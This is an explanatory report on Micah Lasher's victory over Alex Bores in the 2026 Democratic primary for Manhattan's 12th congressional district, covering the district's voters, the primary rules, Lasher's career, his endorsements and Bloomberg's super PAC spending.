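# Micah Lasher's Win in the 2026 Democratic Primary for New York's 12th Congressional District

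## The district, the open seat and the rules of the primary

On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher, who represents part of Manhattan's Upper West Side in the New York State Assembly, won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) with 38.9 percent of the certified vote. Alex Bores, an Assembly member from the Upper East Side and the sponsor of the state's AI safety law, came second with 34.9 percent.

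Both men hoped to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat who had served in Congress since 1992. NY-12 is so heavily Democratic that the primary in effect decided its next representative.

### The district and its voters

NY-12 lies entirely in Manhattan and spans the island from the FDR Drive on the East River to the West Side Highway on the Hudson. *Manhattan Congressional Race to Replace Rep. Nadler Heats Up* (Gronich, 2026) counts 21 neighborhoods in the district. In *District*, Rep. Jerry Nadler's office lists neighborhoods from Morningside Heights and the Upper West and Upper East Sides, through Midtown, Times Square and Hell's Kitchen, to Chelsea, Gramercy Park and Stuyvesant Town, as well as Roosevelt Island in the East River. The district has about 772,000 residents and the smallest area of any congressional district in the country.

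The district is the wealthiest in the city, according to City & State's *Meet the voters of New York's 12th Congressional District* (2026), a set of interviews with residents. The median household income is about $164,000. The district includes Broadway, the United Nations, Meta's New York headquarters and Billionaires' Row, a cluster of luxury apartment towers near the south end of Central Park. Data USA's *Congressional District 12, NY* reports that about 420,000 residents were employed in 2022, including some 84,000 in management and 64,000 in business and financial operations. More than a third of the workforce was therefore in fields that usually call for a degree, which is indirect evidence of how educated the residents are.

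Several people City & State interviewed thought the district's reputation for wealth left out a lot about the area. George Weaver, a community activist at the Fulton Houses, a public housing complex in Chelsea, wanted people to know the district for its public housing. Scott Mulligan, an AI safety advocate who lives on the Upper East Side, talked about voters on Roosevelt Island and in lower Midtown who struggle with housing costs and access to transit.

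Democratic primary voters in the district are mostly over 50. In *Voters 50+ Will Make Up as Much as 75% of Electorate*, AARP New York projected that voters in that age group would cast up to three quarters of the ballots, and it counted nearly 94,000 Democrats aged 65 and over in the district. AARP lobbies for older Americans and has an interest in showing their electoral influence, and 75 percent is the top of its range. Even if the share were somewhat lower, a candidate who did badly with voters over 50 would have found it very hard to win.

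NY-12 also has the largest Jewish constituency of any congressional district, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Halie Soifer, who heads the Jewish Democratic Council of America, estimated in the Washington Examiner's *Will this Upper West Side-based House district elect a full-throated Israel supporter?* that the district has 180,000 Jewish voters, or 23 percent of the electorate. The article added that other estimates run as high as 30 percent. The 180,000 figure looks more like a count of residents than of voters, since it is 23 percent of the district's total population and would be more than half of the votes cast there for president in 2024.

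Jewish Insider described many of these voters as liberal Zionists, who support a Jewish state and have liberal politics. Jewish Currents' *In New York, a Rift in Jewish Politics* cited a 2023 community survey in which the average Jewish resident of the Upper East and Upper West Sides was 50, compared with 41 in the brownstone neighborhoods of Brooklyn. The magazine linked age to views on Israel, since national polls find younger American Jews far more critical of the country's conduct after the attacks of October 7, 2023.

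Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist and a critic of Israel, won the November 2025 mayoral election, but former governor Andrew Cuomo carried NY-12. Jewish Insider's *Crowded field of Democrats seeks to win over Jewish voters* (2025) took that as a sign of how pro-Israel the district is. The result is a limited guide to the Democratic primary, however, because Republicans and independents vote in a mayoral general election but not in the primary. When Emerson College Polling (2026) surveyed likely Democratic primary voters in May, 66 percent of those in NY-12 approved of Mamdani's work as mayor, compared with 78 and 79 percent in the neighboring 7th and 10th districts. The typical primary voter was somewhat to the right of Democrats in Brooklyn but not conservative.

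The district is safely Democratic in general elections. Kamala Harris won 80.8 percent of its presidential vote in 2024 to Donald Trump's 17.2 percent, according to Inside Elections' *New York 12th District*; Joe Biden had won 84.8 percent in 2020. Nadler won his last race, against the Republican Mike Zumbluskas, by 80 percent to 19, and the main forecasters rated the 2026 contest Solid or Safe Democratic, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Members from such districts can stay for decades if no one beats them in a primary. Andrew Yang, the former mayoral candidate, told City & State that he cared who won because the seat would probably be safe for many years.

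### How the East Side and the West Side came to share a seat

Until 2022, Carolyn Maloney represented Manhattan's East Side in the 12th district, which also extended into Queens and Brooklyn, and Nadler represented the West Side in the 10th.

New York redrew its congressional map in 2022, as states do after each census. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed a plan, but the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw it out, holding that the lines had been drawn "with impermissible partisan purpose" (The City, 2022). A lower-court judge then appointed Jonathan Cervas as special master, an outside expert who draws a map for the court. The judge approved his map on May 20, according to *Revised New York State Congressional Electoral Map Formally Approved* (Tannenhauser, 2022).

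The new 12th District gained all of the Upper West Side and Midtown and lost all of its territory in Queens and Brooklyn, according to West Side Spirit's *New Congressional Districts Pit Nadler Against Maloney* (2022). The Nation's *The Latest Act in New York’s Redistricting Circus Is a Killer* reported that the two sides of Central Park had not shared a congressional district for almost a century.

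Nadler and Maloney, who had both entered the House after the 1992 elections and chaired committees, decided to run in the new district. Giroux pointed out in *New York Congressional Map Maintains Nadler-Maloney Matchup* that the map therefore guaranteed that a senior Democratic committee chair would leave the House. The Court of Appeals had moved the congressional primary to August 23 to leave time for the new lines. Gotham Gazette reported that it was the first primary the state had ever held in August and that turnout was low in most races. Nadler won, and Maloney left the House the following January after thirty years.

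In 2022 the West Side's incumbent had beaten the East Side's in the only open contest between them, and in 2026 the two leading candidates again came from opposite sides of Central Park. City & State asked Dan Garodnick, a Lasher supporter who had represented Stuyvesant Town on the City Council, whether Lasher could win votes on the East Side. Garodnick answered that the district "has more in common than it has differences." The 2022 race is an imperfect precedent because it was held in mid-August and matched two incumbents whom their constituents had known for three decades, whereas neither Lasher nor Bores had ever represented more than one Assembly district.

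### Nadler's retirement

Nadler first took office in 1976, when he entered the State Assembly. He represented the Upper West Side there for 16 years before moving to Congress, according to his office's *Biography*. Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, lists him in the 8th district until 2013, the 10th until 2023 and the 12th from then on. The Upper West Side was his base in all three. By 2025 he was 78, in his 17th term, and the longest-serving New Yorker in the House.

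Nadler chaired the House Judiciary Committee from 2019 to 2023 and was one of the managers who presented the case in Trump's first impeachment. When Republicans took the House, he stayed on as the committee's senior Democrat. He gave up that post in December 2024, a day after a younger colleague, Jamie Raskin of Maryland, announced a bid for it and quickly gathered support, according to the Associated Press article *New York Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler says he won’t seek an 18th* (2025).

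Nadler disclosed his retirement in a New York Times interview published on September 1, 2025. He said that watching Biden's 2024 campaign collapse had persuaded him of "the necessity for generational change in the party," and that a younger Democrat in his seat "can maybe do better, can maybe help us more." He thought some change would help Democrats against Trump, though he was not asking for the whole party to turn over. In a statement the next day, quoted in CBS News's *Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler to retire from Congress*, he called it the right time "to pass the torch to a new generation."

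Others had been pressing the same argument on him. After Raskin's move the previous winter, Nadler also faced a primary challenge from Liam Elkind, a 26-year-old who had told CBS News in August that the party needed to be "more generationally relevant." Nadler cited neither man in the remarks the two outlets reported, and it is hard to say how much either influenced him. He did not tell the Times whom he wanted to succeed him, but he endorsed Lasher in February 2026.

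His announcement came almost ten months before the primary. Eight candidates were on the ballot: Lasher; Bores; George Conway, a lawyer who co-founded the anti-Trump Lincoln Project; Jack Schlossberg, a writer, social media personality and grandson of President John F. Kennedy; Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist; Laura Dunn, an attorney; Christopher Diep, a tutor and software engineer; and Patrick Timmins, who had run for Manhattan district attorney in 2025.

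### A closed primary with one vote each

New York holds closed primaries, in which only a party's enrolled voters choose its nominee. Some states let independents take part, but New York excludes them unless they formally change their registration, as IVN's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams Once Benefited from Ranked Choice Voting* (2025) explains. Republicans are few in NY-12, so the rule matters more for independents who would happily vote for a Democrat in November. Those independents had no say in the primary, which was the only contest in doubt.

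The winner needed only more votes than any other candidate, not a majority. The primary did not use ranked-choice voting, which New Yorkers had used in the mayoral primary a year earlier. Under that system, voters rank up to five candidates. If no one has more than half of the first choices, officials eliminate the last-place candidate, move those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeat until two candidates remain.

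Ranked choice voting applies only to city offices. A 2019 amendment to the City Charter introduced it for primaries and special elections for mayor, public advocate, comptroller, borough president and City Council. The New York City Board of Elections, in *Ranked Choice Voting for NYC Local Elections*, lists Congress among the offices that do not use it. NYC Votes' *NYC uses ranked choice voting for local offices*, from the city's campaign finance agency, also excludes state and national offices.

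With eight candidates and a four-point gap between the top two, the lack of ranked-choice voting could conceivably have decided the outcome. About 26 percent of voters chose someone other than Lasher or Bores. Under ranked-choice voting, their ballots would have gone to whichever of the two they ranked higher. If every one of them had ranked at least one of the pair, Bores would have needed about 58 percent of those ballots to overtake Lasher. The actual ballots recorded only one choice, so they can't show whether he would have got them. The city's older system, applied to this race, would have led to a runoff. According to NYC Votes, citywide races before ranked-choice voting went to a runoff if the leader had less than 40 percent, and Lasher's share was just under that.

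The plurality rule also affects how people campaign. NYC Votes argues that ranking makes candidates more civil, because each wants to be the second choice of a rival's supporters. The agency promotes ranking, but the incentive is real enough, and it was missing in NY-12, where a candidate gained nothing from being a voter's second choice.

### What a super PAC may do

Much of the advertising in the race came from groups outside the campaigns, chiefly super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but they may not give money to candidates or parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to 2010, when the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (FEC), allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. A related case, *SpeechNow v. FEC*,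 and decisions by the FEC, which enforces campaign finance law, then allowed committees to pool such money. The FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010) confirmed that committees that only make independent expenditures may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees.

An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* explains that the spending is independent only if it is not made in cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their request or suggestion. A super PAC could therefore buy a month of television advertisements against Bores, but it could not ask Lasher's staff which neighborhoods to reach or pay for an advertisement that his campaign had requested. In the FEC's form letter for new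 super PACs, the treasurer pledges that the committee will make no contributions to federal candidates, "whether direct, in-kind, or via coordinated communications."

Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that the original source of the money is not always disclosed, because a donor may itself be an organization that raises funds elsewhere. In NY-12, groups with a stake in AI policy spent about $27 million for and against Bores. The law barred any super PACs among them from contributing to his campaign or Lasher's.

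## Lasher's career before the race, 1981 to 2025

Micah Lasher had been active in New York politics for almost three decades when Nadler announced his retirement, but he had held elected office for only eight months. For most of those decades he had worked for other politicians, first as a campaign consultant and then as a lobbyist and senior aide.

### Childhood and first campaigns

Lasher was born in Manhattan on December 18, 1981. In a questionnaire for Citizens Union, a good-government group, Lasher (2024) wrote that he lived on the West Side until early elementary school and that his family moved back in 1995. The family spent the six years in between in New Jersey, he told Saltonstall (2026) in *An Interview With the UWS Elected Official*. His official biography, the New York State Assembly's *Micah C. Lasher*, leaves out those years and states that he "has spent his life on the West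 Side."

As a boy, Lasher performed magic on NBC's *Today* show, and at 14 he published a 224-page book of tricks, according to The New York Times' *Bloomberg's Man in Albany Is Young but Seasoned* (2010). The Forward's *From Jewish teen magician to congressional contender* adds that he hired a publicist at 12.

Lasher joined Nadler's political club in 1996, while a student at Stuyvesant High School, according to Politico's *Who is Micah Lasher, Nadler's heir apparent?* (2025). In 1998, at 16, he was deputy manager of Eric Schneiderman's winning campaign for the State Senate. That same year, the administration shut down the school newspaper, which he was editing, over an April Fools' issue that mocked teachers and criticized seniority rules. Lasher and his allies covered the school in fliers and petitions until the administration gave in.

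As a student at New York University, Lasher helped found the consulting firm that became SKDKnickerbocker, now called SKDK. The firm advised candidates, labor unions and nonprofits. The New York Times reported that he helped manage 76 campaigns there and won about three quarters of them.

In 2001, at 19, Lasher worked for Mark Green, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for mayor, and helped design a leaflet that reprinted a New York Post cartoon of Green's rival, Fernando Ferrer, kissing the Rev. Al Sharpton's backside. Critics called the leaflet racist. Lasher later told the Times that it was "something that I deeply regret being a part of," and stressed how inexperienced he had been. Green won the nomination, but the party did not unite behind him and he narrowly lost the election to Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher was working a little over seven years later.

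### Bloomberg's lobbyist in Albany

Before that, Lasher worked for Nadler, starting in 2007. He handled West Side issues and helped constituents who had problems with government agencies, according to his campaign's *About Micah*. Some accounts have him staying until 2009, but he lists the job as ending in 2008. By late January 2009 he had started as chief lobbyist for the city's Department of Education, according to Chalkbeat's *Micah Lasher, a Stuy alum, takes over as DOE’s chief lobbyist* (2009).

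His main task there was to preserve mayoral control. The 2002 law that put the mayor in charge of the city's schools was due to expire at the end of June 2009, and the Legislature renewed it that summer. In January 2010 Bloomberg promoted Lasher to director of state legislative affairs, which made him the city's chief lobbyist. The mayor's press release, which Chalkbeat reprinted in *Magical wunderkind lobbyist Micah Lasher gets promoted* (2010), credited him with helping to lead the effort on mayoral control.

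New York City needs the state's approval for much of what it wants to do, including changes to its pensions and schools. The director therefore negotiates with the governor and legislators for the whole city government. Lasher and a staff of eight read every significant bill in the Legislature and wrote memos on them, yellow for support and pink for opposition. He also had to soothe legislators whom the mayor insulted. When Lasher learned in April 2010 that Bloomberg was about to dismiss a property tax cut as "craziness," he immediately called the Senate Democrats who had proposed it.

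The Times reported that Lasher stayed up all night helping to write a bill to allow more charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently of the school district. He missed a provision that would have stripped the State University of New York of its power to approve charter schools. After an angry email from a charter school advocate, he spent two hours on the phone and helped broker a deal to restore that power. The Assembly passed the bill an hour later. He was also pushing, with little hope of success, to end the seniority protections for teachers that his student newspaper had criticized.

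Friends told the Times that Lasher was a devout liberal who had winced when Bloomberg changed the term limits law so he could run again. The change also led Lasher to give up his own hope of running for the City Council in 2009.

### StudentsFirstNY and the teachers' unions

In April 2012 the founders of StudentsFirstNY chose Lasher as executive director. The group was the state branch of a national organization started by Michelle Rhee, a former Washington, D.C., schools chancellor. Joel Klein, who had run New York City's schools under Bloomberg, chaired the board. In its launch announcement, StudentsFirstNY also listed the hedge fund managers Daniel Loeb and Paul Tudor Jones as directors, along with Eva Moskowitz, who ran a charter school network.

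StudentsFirstNY's organizers wanted Bloomberg's school policies to outlast him and meant the group to be a political counterweight to the teachers' unions, according to *Mayor's work on schools gets a backer* (Fleisher, 2012). Bloomberg had pushed to close schools with poor results, open charter schools and end job protections for teachers. The group planned to raise about $10 million a year for advertising, lobbying and political contributions.

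StudentsFirstNY's recorded political spending in 2012 was much smaller, at a little over $100,000 according to Chalkbeat's *Cuomo, GOP were StudentsFirstNY’s top recipients in 2012*. Of that, $50,000 went to the State Senate Republicans' campaign committee. Another $10,000 went to the Independent Democratic Conference and its leader. The conference was a breakaway group of Democratic senators whose deal with the Republicans kept the other Democrats out of power. The state teachers' union, which spent $4.5 million on that year's elections, also gave the Republican committee $50,000, so the donations to Republicans by Lasher's group were less unusual than they look, although they made up a far larger share of its spending.

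The state teachers' union, NYSUT (2012), listed StudentsFirstNY among the big-money groups with "anti-union, anti-public education agendas" that it warned its members about. The dispute became personal when Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor, accused the city's union, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), of protecting teachers found guilty of sexual misconduct. Leo Casey, a UFT official, replied in a blog post titled "Blood Libel" that Brown, Lasher, Bloomberg and others had slandered the union. The phrase refers to the old lie that Jews murder Christian children. Lasher, who is Jewish, condemned it on television, according to StudentsFirstNY's *Latest News*.

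Lasher defended his organization as "a union for students" and argued that the interests of the teachers' union and of schoolchildren sometimes diverged. In StudentsFirstNY's *SFNY's Micah Lasher*, he replied to a charter school leader who thought formal teacher evaluations were too rigid. He noted that her schools could already hire and fire freely, while traditional public schools, which taught the vast majority of children, could not and so needed a formal way to tell good teachers from bad ones. His argument depends on the ratings being accurate enough for this, which critics who objected to judging teachers by test scores did not accept.

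Lasher stayed at StudentsFirstNY for about a year. The group failed to press the UFT into an agreement on evaluations, and union-backed coalitions had more success with the 2013 mayoral candidates, according to Chalkbeat's *As Micah Lasher exits, next steps for StudentsFirstNY up in air*. Lasher did help head off a bill that would have weakened mayoral control. Mark Weprin, a City Council member who had sued the city over its charter school policies, congratulated him on leaving and hoped they could "go back to agreeing on things."

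### The attorney general's office and the 2016 Senate race

Lasher left in March 2013 to become chief of staff to Schneiderman, by then the state attorney general. He helped run an office with 1,800 employees and 23 bureaus. His campaign says he was "integrally involved" in virtually all of the office's significant matters, including investigations of fossil fuel companies and the creation of a special prosecutor for deaths involving the police.

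The best-known case concerned Trump University, a business that sold real estate seminars under Donald Trump's name. Schneiderman sued in 2013, alleging that it had defrauded its students. Lasher helped coordinate the suit, but he is not a lawyer, so he probably worked more on managing the case than on the legal argument. Trump settled that suit and two others for $25 million in November 2016, after Lasher had left.

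By his own account, Lasher worked with Citizens Union in 2015 to draft the End Corruption Now Act, a package from the attorney general's office that would have lowered contribution limits, created public matching funds for campaigns and banned outside income for legislators. He wrote in the 2024 questionnaire that many of its proposals later became law in some form.

Corruption was also the theme of Lasher's first campaign for office, according to Citizens Union's *Micah Lasher*. In 2016 he ran for the State Senate in the 31st district, on the northern and western edge of Manhattan, after Adriano Espaillat gave up the seat to run for Congress. Marisol Alcantara, a labor organizer, won the Democratic primary with 8,469 votes, or 32.7 percent. Lasher had 8,175, or 31.5 percent, and Robert Jackson, a former City Council member, had 7,936. Lasher lost by 294 votes out of nearly 26,000, under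 the same plurality rule that applied in NY-12 ten years later.

Lasher's education work had come up in the campaign. *Why Robert Jackson Should Be Elected to the State Senate* (Ravitch, 2016) argued against him, citing his work for Bloomberg and StudentsFirstNY and criticizing him for leaving it off his campaign literature. The margin was so small that the issue could have cost him the seat, as could almost any other factor. Alcantara later joined the Independent Democratic Conference, the breakaway group that StudentsFirstNY had supported under Lasher.

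### Sidewalk Labs

From about 2017 to 2020, Lasher worked outside politics as head of policy and communications at Sidewalk Labs. The company, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, developed technology and designs for cities. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, had also worked in the Bloomberg administration.

Its largest project was in Toronto. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs to draw up a plan for Quayside, a site of about 12 acres on the city's eastern waterfront. The company proposed tall timber buildings, much lower carbon emissions and housing with 40 percent of the units below market price. It had to pay for the plan itself, and Waterfront Toronto could still reject it.

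People in Toronto worried about what Sidewalk Labs would do with data from cameras and sensors in public places. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner advising the project, wanted every sensor to remove identifying details as it collected data, as she explained in The Logic's *Privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigns as adviser to Sidewalk Labs*. She quit in October 2018 because other companies working at Quayside might still have access to identifiable data. Sidewalk Labs replied that it should not set rules for other companies on its own and proposed that an independent Civic Data Trust write them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Smart Cities*.

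The trust also drew objections from Brian Beamish, then Ontario's privacy commissioner. He thought the plan lacked independent public oversight and overlapped with the work of existing regulators, according to Digital Watch's *Canadian privacy commissioner raises concerns over Toronto’s Sidewalk Labs plans*. He also objected that the city would have had to apply to the trust before collecting data in the area, although the law already allowed it to do so.

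Lasher appeared with Doctoroff before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on April 2, 2019. The committee's *Evidence* (2019) records Doctoroff's promise that the company would not sell personal data from the project or use it for advertising. The company also promised to obey any new privacy laws. It is unclear how much Lasher helped design the data plan, but given his title, explaining it to governments and the public was presumably a large part of his job.

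Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Botero Arcila (2025) writes in *Lessons from Sidewalk Toronto* that the pandemic, local opposition, and a lawsuit by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association all contributed to the collapse. She also argues that privacy and data protection laws are poorly suited to addressing the risks of such projects.

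### Hochul's policy director

In 2021, Lasher managed the unsuccessful mayoral campaign of Scott Stringer, whom he had informally advised at 17. That November, Kathy Hochul, who had recently become governor after Andrew Cuomo resigned, appointed him director of policy. He left on January 10, 2024, according to NY1's *Micah Lasher leaves post as Hochul’s director of policy* (2024), although he lists his time in the job as 2021 to 2023.

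Two Supreme Court decisions in June 2022 shaped much of his work there. The first struck down New York's limits on carrying concealed guns, and the second, a day later, ended the constitutional right to abortion. Lasher helped write the state's response to both. According to his official biography, he played a leading role in drafting new gun laws after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde and helped pass protections for abortion providers and patients. He also worked on tying the minimum wage to inflation and on a $1 billion plan for mental health care.

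Lasher's largest project was the New York Housing Compact, which Hochul proposed in 2023 to increase housing construction and overcome restrictive local zoning. The Legislature did not pass it. Lasher's official biography says he "helped craft" the plan, while his congressional campaign's *Meet Micah Lasher* calls him its author. The first description is safer, since a plan of that size usually has many authors.

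### The 2024 race and his record in the Assembly

A week after leaving Hochul's office, Lasher entered the race for the 69th Assembly district, which covers Morningside Heights and part of the Upper West Side (Saltonstall, 2024, *Micah Lasher Announces Candidacy for UWS, Morningside Heights Assembly District*). Daniel O'Donnell was giving up the seat after more than 20 years. Nadler backed Lasher, while O'Donnell supported Eli Northrup, a public defender.

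Lasher's platform was largely local. He wanted tax incentives, and possibly penalties, to make landlords finish facade repairs and take down the sidewalk sheds that protect pedestrians during the work. He told Saltonstall (2024), in *A WSR Conversation With Candidate Micah Lasher*, that owners had two perverse incentives to leave storefronts empty. A vacant shop brings in no income, which lowers the building's property tax assessment. Banks often value a building by the rent its owner expects to charge, so an owner who holds out for a high rent may be able to borrow more.

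Charter schools came up again when Minsky (2024), a public school parent who supported Northrup, wrote that Lasher's work for Bloomberg and StudentsFirstNY had drained public schools that served children of color. The unions, however, were no longer at odds with him. According to his campaign's *Micah Lasher Endorsed by New York’s Teachers*, both the UFT and the state union endorsed him, and he had worked with them on a program to improve reading instruction. Robert Jackson, his opponent in 2016 and by then a state senator, also supported him. Some UFT members objected. According to a resolution on Ed Notes Online, a blog critical of the union's leadership, neither the executive board nor the delegate assembly had voted on the endorsement.

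Lasher won the June primary with 7,410 votes (52.6 percent) to Northrup's 4,839 (34.4 percent). Three other candidates shared most of the remaining votes. He ran unopposed in November and took office on January 1, 2025.

Much of Lasher's legislation responded to the second Trump administration. The first significant bill he introduced, which the Legislature passed in June 2025, lets New Yorkers and the state attorney general bring housing discrimination cases under state law without proving that a landlord intended to discriminate. Lasher wanted state law to be as strong as the federal Fair Housing Act in case Trump weakened federal enforcement. He also sponsored the FAIR Business Practices Act. The state's consumer protection law already covered deceptive practices, and the act added unfair and abusive ones. *In the Race to Succeed Nadler* (Walsh, 2026) described it as the first such act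 in 45 years.

Lasher's other bills drew attention but were slower to become law, if they did at all. One would have required an estimate of tariff costs on car purchases. Another would have denied recognition for free legal work that law firms did under deals with Trump. After protesters outside a Manhattan synagogue chanted "Globalize the intifada" in November 2025, Lasher proposed a 25-foot buffer zone around houses of worship and health care facilities. He also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety bill.

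When Texas Republicans set out to redraw their state's congressional districts in the summer of 2025, Lasher and Michael Gianaris, the deputy leader of the State Senate, introduced a constitutional amendment that would let New York redraw its own districts mid-decade if another state did. Two successively elected legislatures and then the voters must approve any amendment to the state constitution, so the proposal could not have changed the map for the 2026 election.

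## How the field formed and who backed Lasher, September 2025 to June 2026

Lasher filed papers to run for Congress on September 4, 2025, three days after Nadler disclosed that he would retire. His campaign treasurer was Nadler's chief of staff, according to City & State's *Micah Lasher files to run for Congress* (2025). Nadler did not formally endorse him for another five months, but a Manhattan political insider had already told City & State (2025) that Lasher was "like a son to Jerry."

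Lasher announced his candidacy on September 15. In The New York Times' *Lasher, Nadler’s Protégé, Says He Is Running to Succeed His Mentor* (2025), he called himself a "practical progressive" and said his top priority was fighting the Trump administration. After a career mostly behind the scenes, he found being the candidate "not infrequently terrifying."

Only Liam Elkind had entered the race before Lasher, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher, UWS Assemblymember, Announces Bid to Succeed Jerry Nadler in Congress* (2025). Alex Bores, Jack Schlossberg and Erik Bottcher, a City Council member from the West Side, were considering a run. Bottcher, who could have split the West Side vote with Lasher, instead moved to the State Senate and endorsed him. This mattered because a plurality would decide the race. By February, 12 Democrats were running.

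### The main rivals

Alex Bores, Lasher's Assembly colleague, had worked for Palantir, the data analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded. In *Candidate Answers to JOLDC*, a questionnaire from the Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club, Bores wrote that he had passed 32 bills and would be only the second Democrat in Congress with a computer science degree. His sponsorship of the RAISE Act drew most of the AI-linked spending in the race. His backers included Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's former congresswoman, and Our Revolution, a progressive group affiliated with Senator Bernie Sanders.

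Jack Schlossberg entered the race on November 12, at age 32. He had a Harvard law degree and had covered politics for Vogue, according to Bloomberg Government's *JFK's Grandson Joins Race for Manhattan Congressional Seat* (2025). He was better known for his online videos, many of which attacked his cousin Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary. His most prominent supporter was Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, whose plan to endorse him became public in February.

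George Conway filed to run on December 22, as Bloomberg Government's *George Conway to Run as a Democrat for Nadler’s Manhattan Seat* (2025) reported. He was a former Republican and the ex-husband of Kellyanne Conway, a longtime Trump adviser. In the 1990s, he had helped behind the scenes to bring about Bill Clinton's impeachment. He centered his campaign on opposing Trump.

Nina Schwalbe, the public health specialist, had much less money than the others. The Candidate's *2026 NY-12 U.S. House Race*, which compiles federal filings, lists $402,237 in contributions to her campaign, about an eighth of Conway's total. Voters began to notice her only toward the end of the race, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

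### From the West Side to the governor

Lasher's first endorsements came on September 22, a week after his launch, all from people with roots in West Side politics. City & State's *Upper West Side elected officials back Micah Lasher’s congressional run* (2025) named Assembly Member Linda Rosenthal, City Council Members Gale Brewer and Shaun Abreu, former comptroller Scott Stringer and former Manhattan borough president Ruth Messinger. Messinger has a following among progressives, some of whom might have distrusted Lasher because he was a former aide to Michael Bloomberg.

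Mark Levine, who had just been elected city comptroller, endorsed Lasher on November 13, the day after Schlossberg entered the race. City & State's *Mark Levine endorses Assembly Member Micah Lasher in NY-12* (2025) called Lasher the clear favorite of "the Upper West Side political machine."

In December, Deborah Glick, the first openly gay member of the state Legislature, endorsed Lasher. In a statement in City & State's *Glick endorses Lasher for NY-12* (2025), she praised him as a legislator who had "taken on tough fights and gotten results." Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan borough president, also supported him.

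Nadler officially endorsed Lasher on February 9, 2026. Because Nadler was popular in the district, his endorsement probably carried more weight with voters there than any other. It also gave Lasher a prominent supporter of his own just after the news about Pelosi, Schlossberg's best-known ally. Saltonstall (2026), in *Jerry Nadler Officially Endorses UWS Assemblymember Micah Lasher as His Successor*, quoted a video in which Nadler praised Lasher's record "not just on one issue, but across the many fronts" where Democrats needed to be stronger.

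Nadler then campaigned for him. He told Walsh, who profiled Lasher for The Nation in June, that he would not have retired without a successor he trusted, and that Schlossberg was "totally unqualified." The day before the primary, *Jerry Nadler Is Still Campaigning* (Nichols, 2026) described Nadler as working overtime for Lasher.

Bloomberg endorsed Lasher on March 12. His statement described Lasher as tested in government, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026), but Bloomberg's main contribution was money.

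Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher on April 13. She was the highest-ranking state official to back him, and she could vouch for his work as her policy director. She told Politico that he was the person to defend New York against the Trump administration. Her statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hochul endorses former staffer Micah Lasher in packed primary to replace Jerry* (2026), praised his ability to make change "not just on one issue, but on the many fronts" where Democrats had to fight. Nadler had used almost the same wording two months earlier. Neither statement mentioned Bores, but he was the candidate voters associated with a single issue, and the repetition suggests that Lasher's allies had chosen to make that their case against him.

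Lasher also had the support of most of the district's Democratic organizations. Walsh listed groups including the Village Independent Democrats, a long-established club, and Third Act NYC, which organizes older activists. Club endorsements get little press, but club members canvass and vote in primaries, and a group of older activists was useful because the electorate was so old.

### Where his support ran out

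Lasher had much less support among his Assembly colleagues. In the Jim Owles questionnaire, Bores wrote that 12 of the 14 Assembly members who had endorsed in the race had chosen Bores, and he presented this as the judgment of people who had worked with both men. Bores was seeking an endorsement when he gave this count, but it is consistent with the names Lasher's side had publicized. The other two members are presumably Rosenthal and Glick.

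Most of the state legislators who took a side preferred Bores, though there are reasons not to read too much into that. Lasher was still new to the Assembly when the race began, and Bores had had more time to make friends there. Most of the Assembly's 150 members also represent places outside Manhattan and have few supporters in NY-12 to bring along. Still, the legislators' preference did not fit well with Lasher's campaign as the candidate who knew how to get things done in a legislature.

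LGBTQ endorsements were also split. The Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies* called him the "overwhelming choice" of the community's leaders and activists and cited Hoylman-Sigal and Glick, but the Stonewall Democrats and Equality New York endorsed Bores. Lasher tended to do better with elected officials than with advocacy organizations.

Abundance NY, a group that wants more housing construction, endorsed both men and told its supporters to vote for either. It praised Lasher's long record in government and said its endorsement was also meant to stop other candidates. It objected to Schlossberg mainly because he had rallied public housing tenants against a redevelopment plan that the group considered badly needed.

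The endorsements were a problem for some voters. Critics quoted in New York magazine saw Lasher as the establishment candidate in a year when many Democrats were angry with their leaders. Lasher hired Morris Katz, an adviser to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, as a media strategist. Walsh took the hire as a sign that Lasher knew experience and endorsements would not be enough.

### Bloomberg's $10 million

The day after Bloomberg's endorsement, Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Bloomberg planned to put about $5 million into a new super PAC for Lasher. He eventually gave about $10 million.

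Bloomberg was the only donor to the committee, Stand for New York PAC. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC on June 11, lists $10 million in contributions, with the second $5 million arriving on May 14. The committee had spent about $3 million by the end of March, less than three weeks after Bloomberg endorsed Lasher. By June 3 it had spent $8.73 million and had $1.27 million left.

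Of the $8.73 million, $7.55 million went to independent expenditures. The committee classed the other $1.18 million as operating costs, but that included an $803,662 media purchase on June 3, so very little went to overhead. Independent expenditures for Lasher total $8.66 million in a later tally by the Campaign Finance Dashboard, a website that compiles federal filings. The commonly quoted $10 million is therefore the amount Bloomberg gave, and reported spending on messages to voters was somewhat lower.

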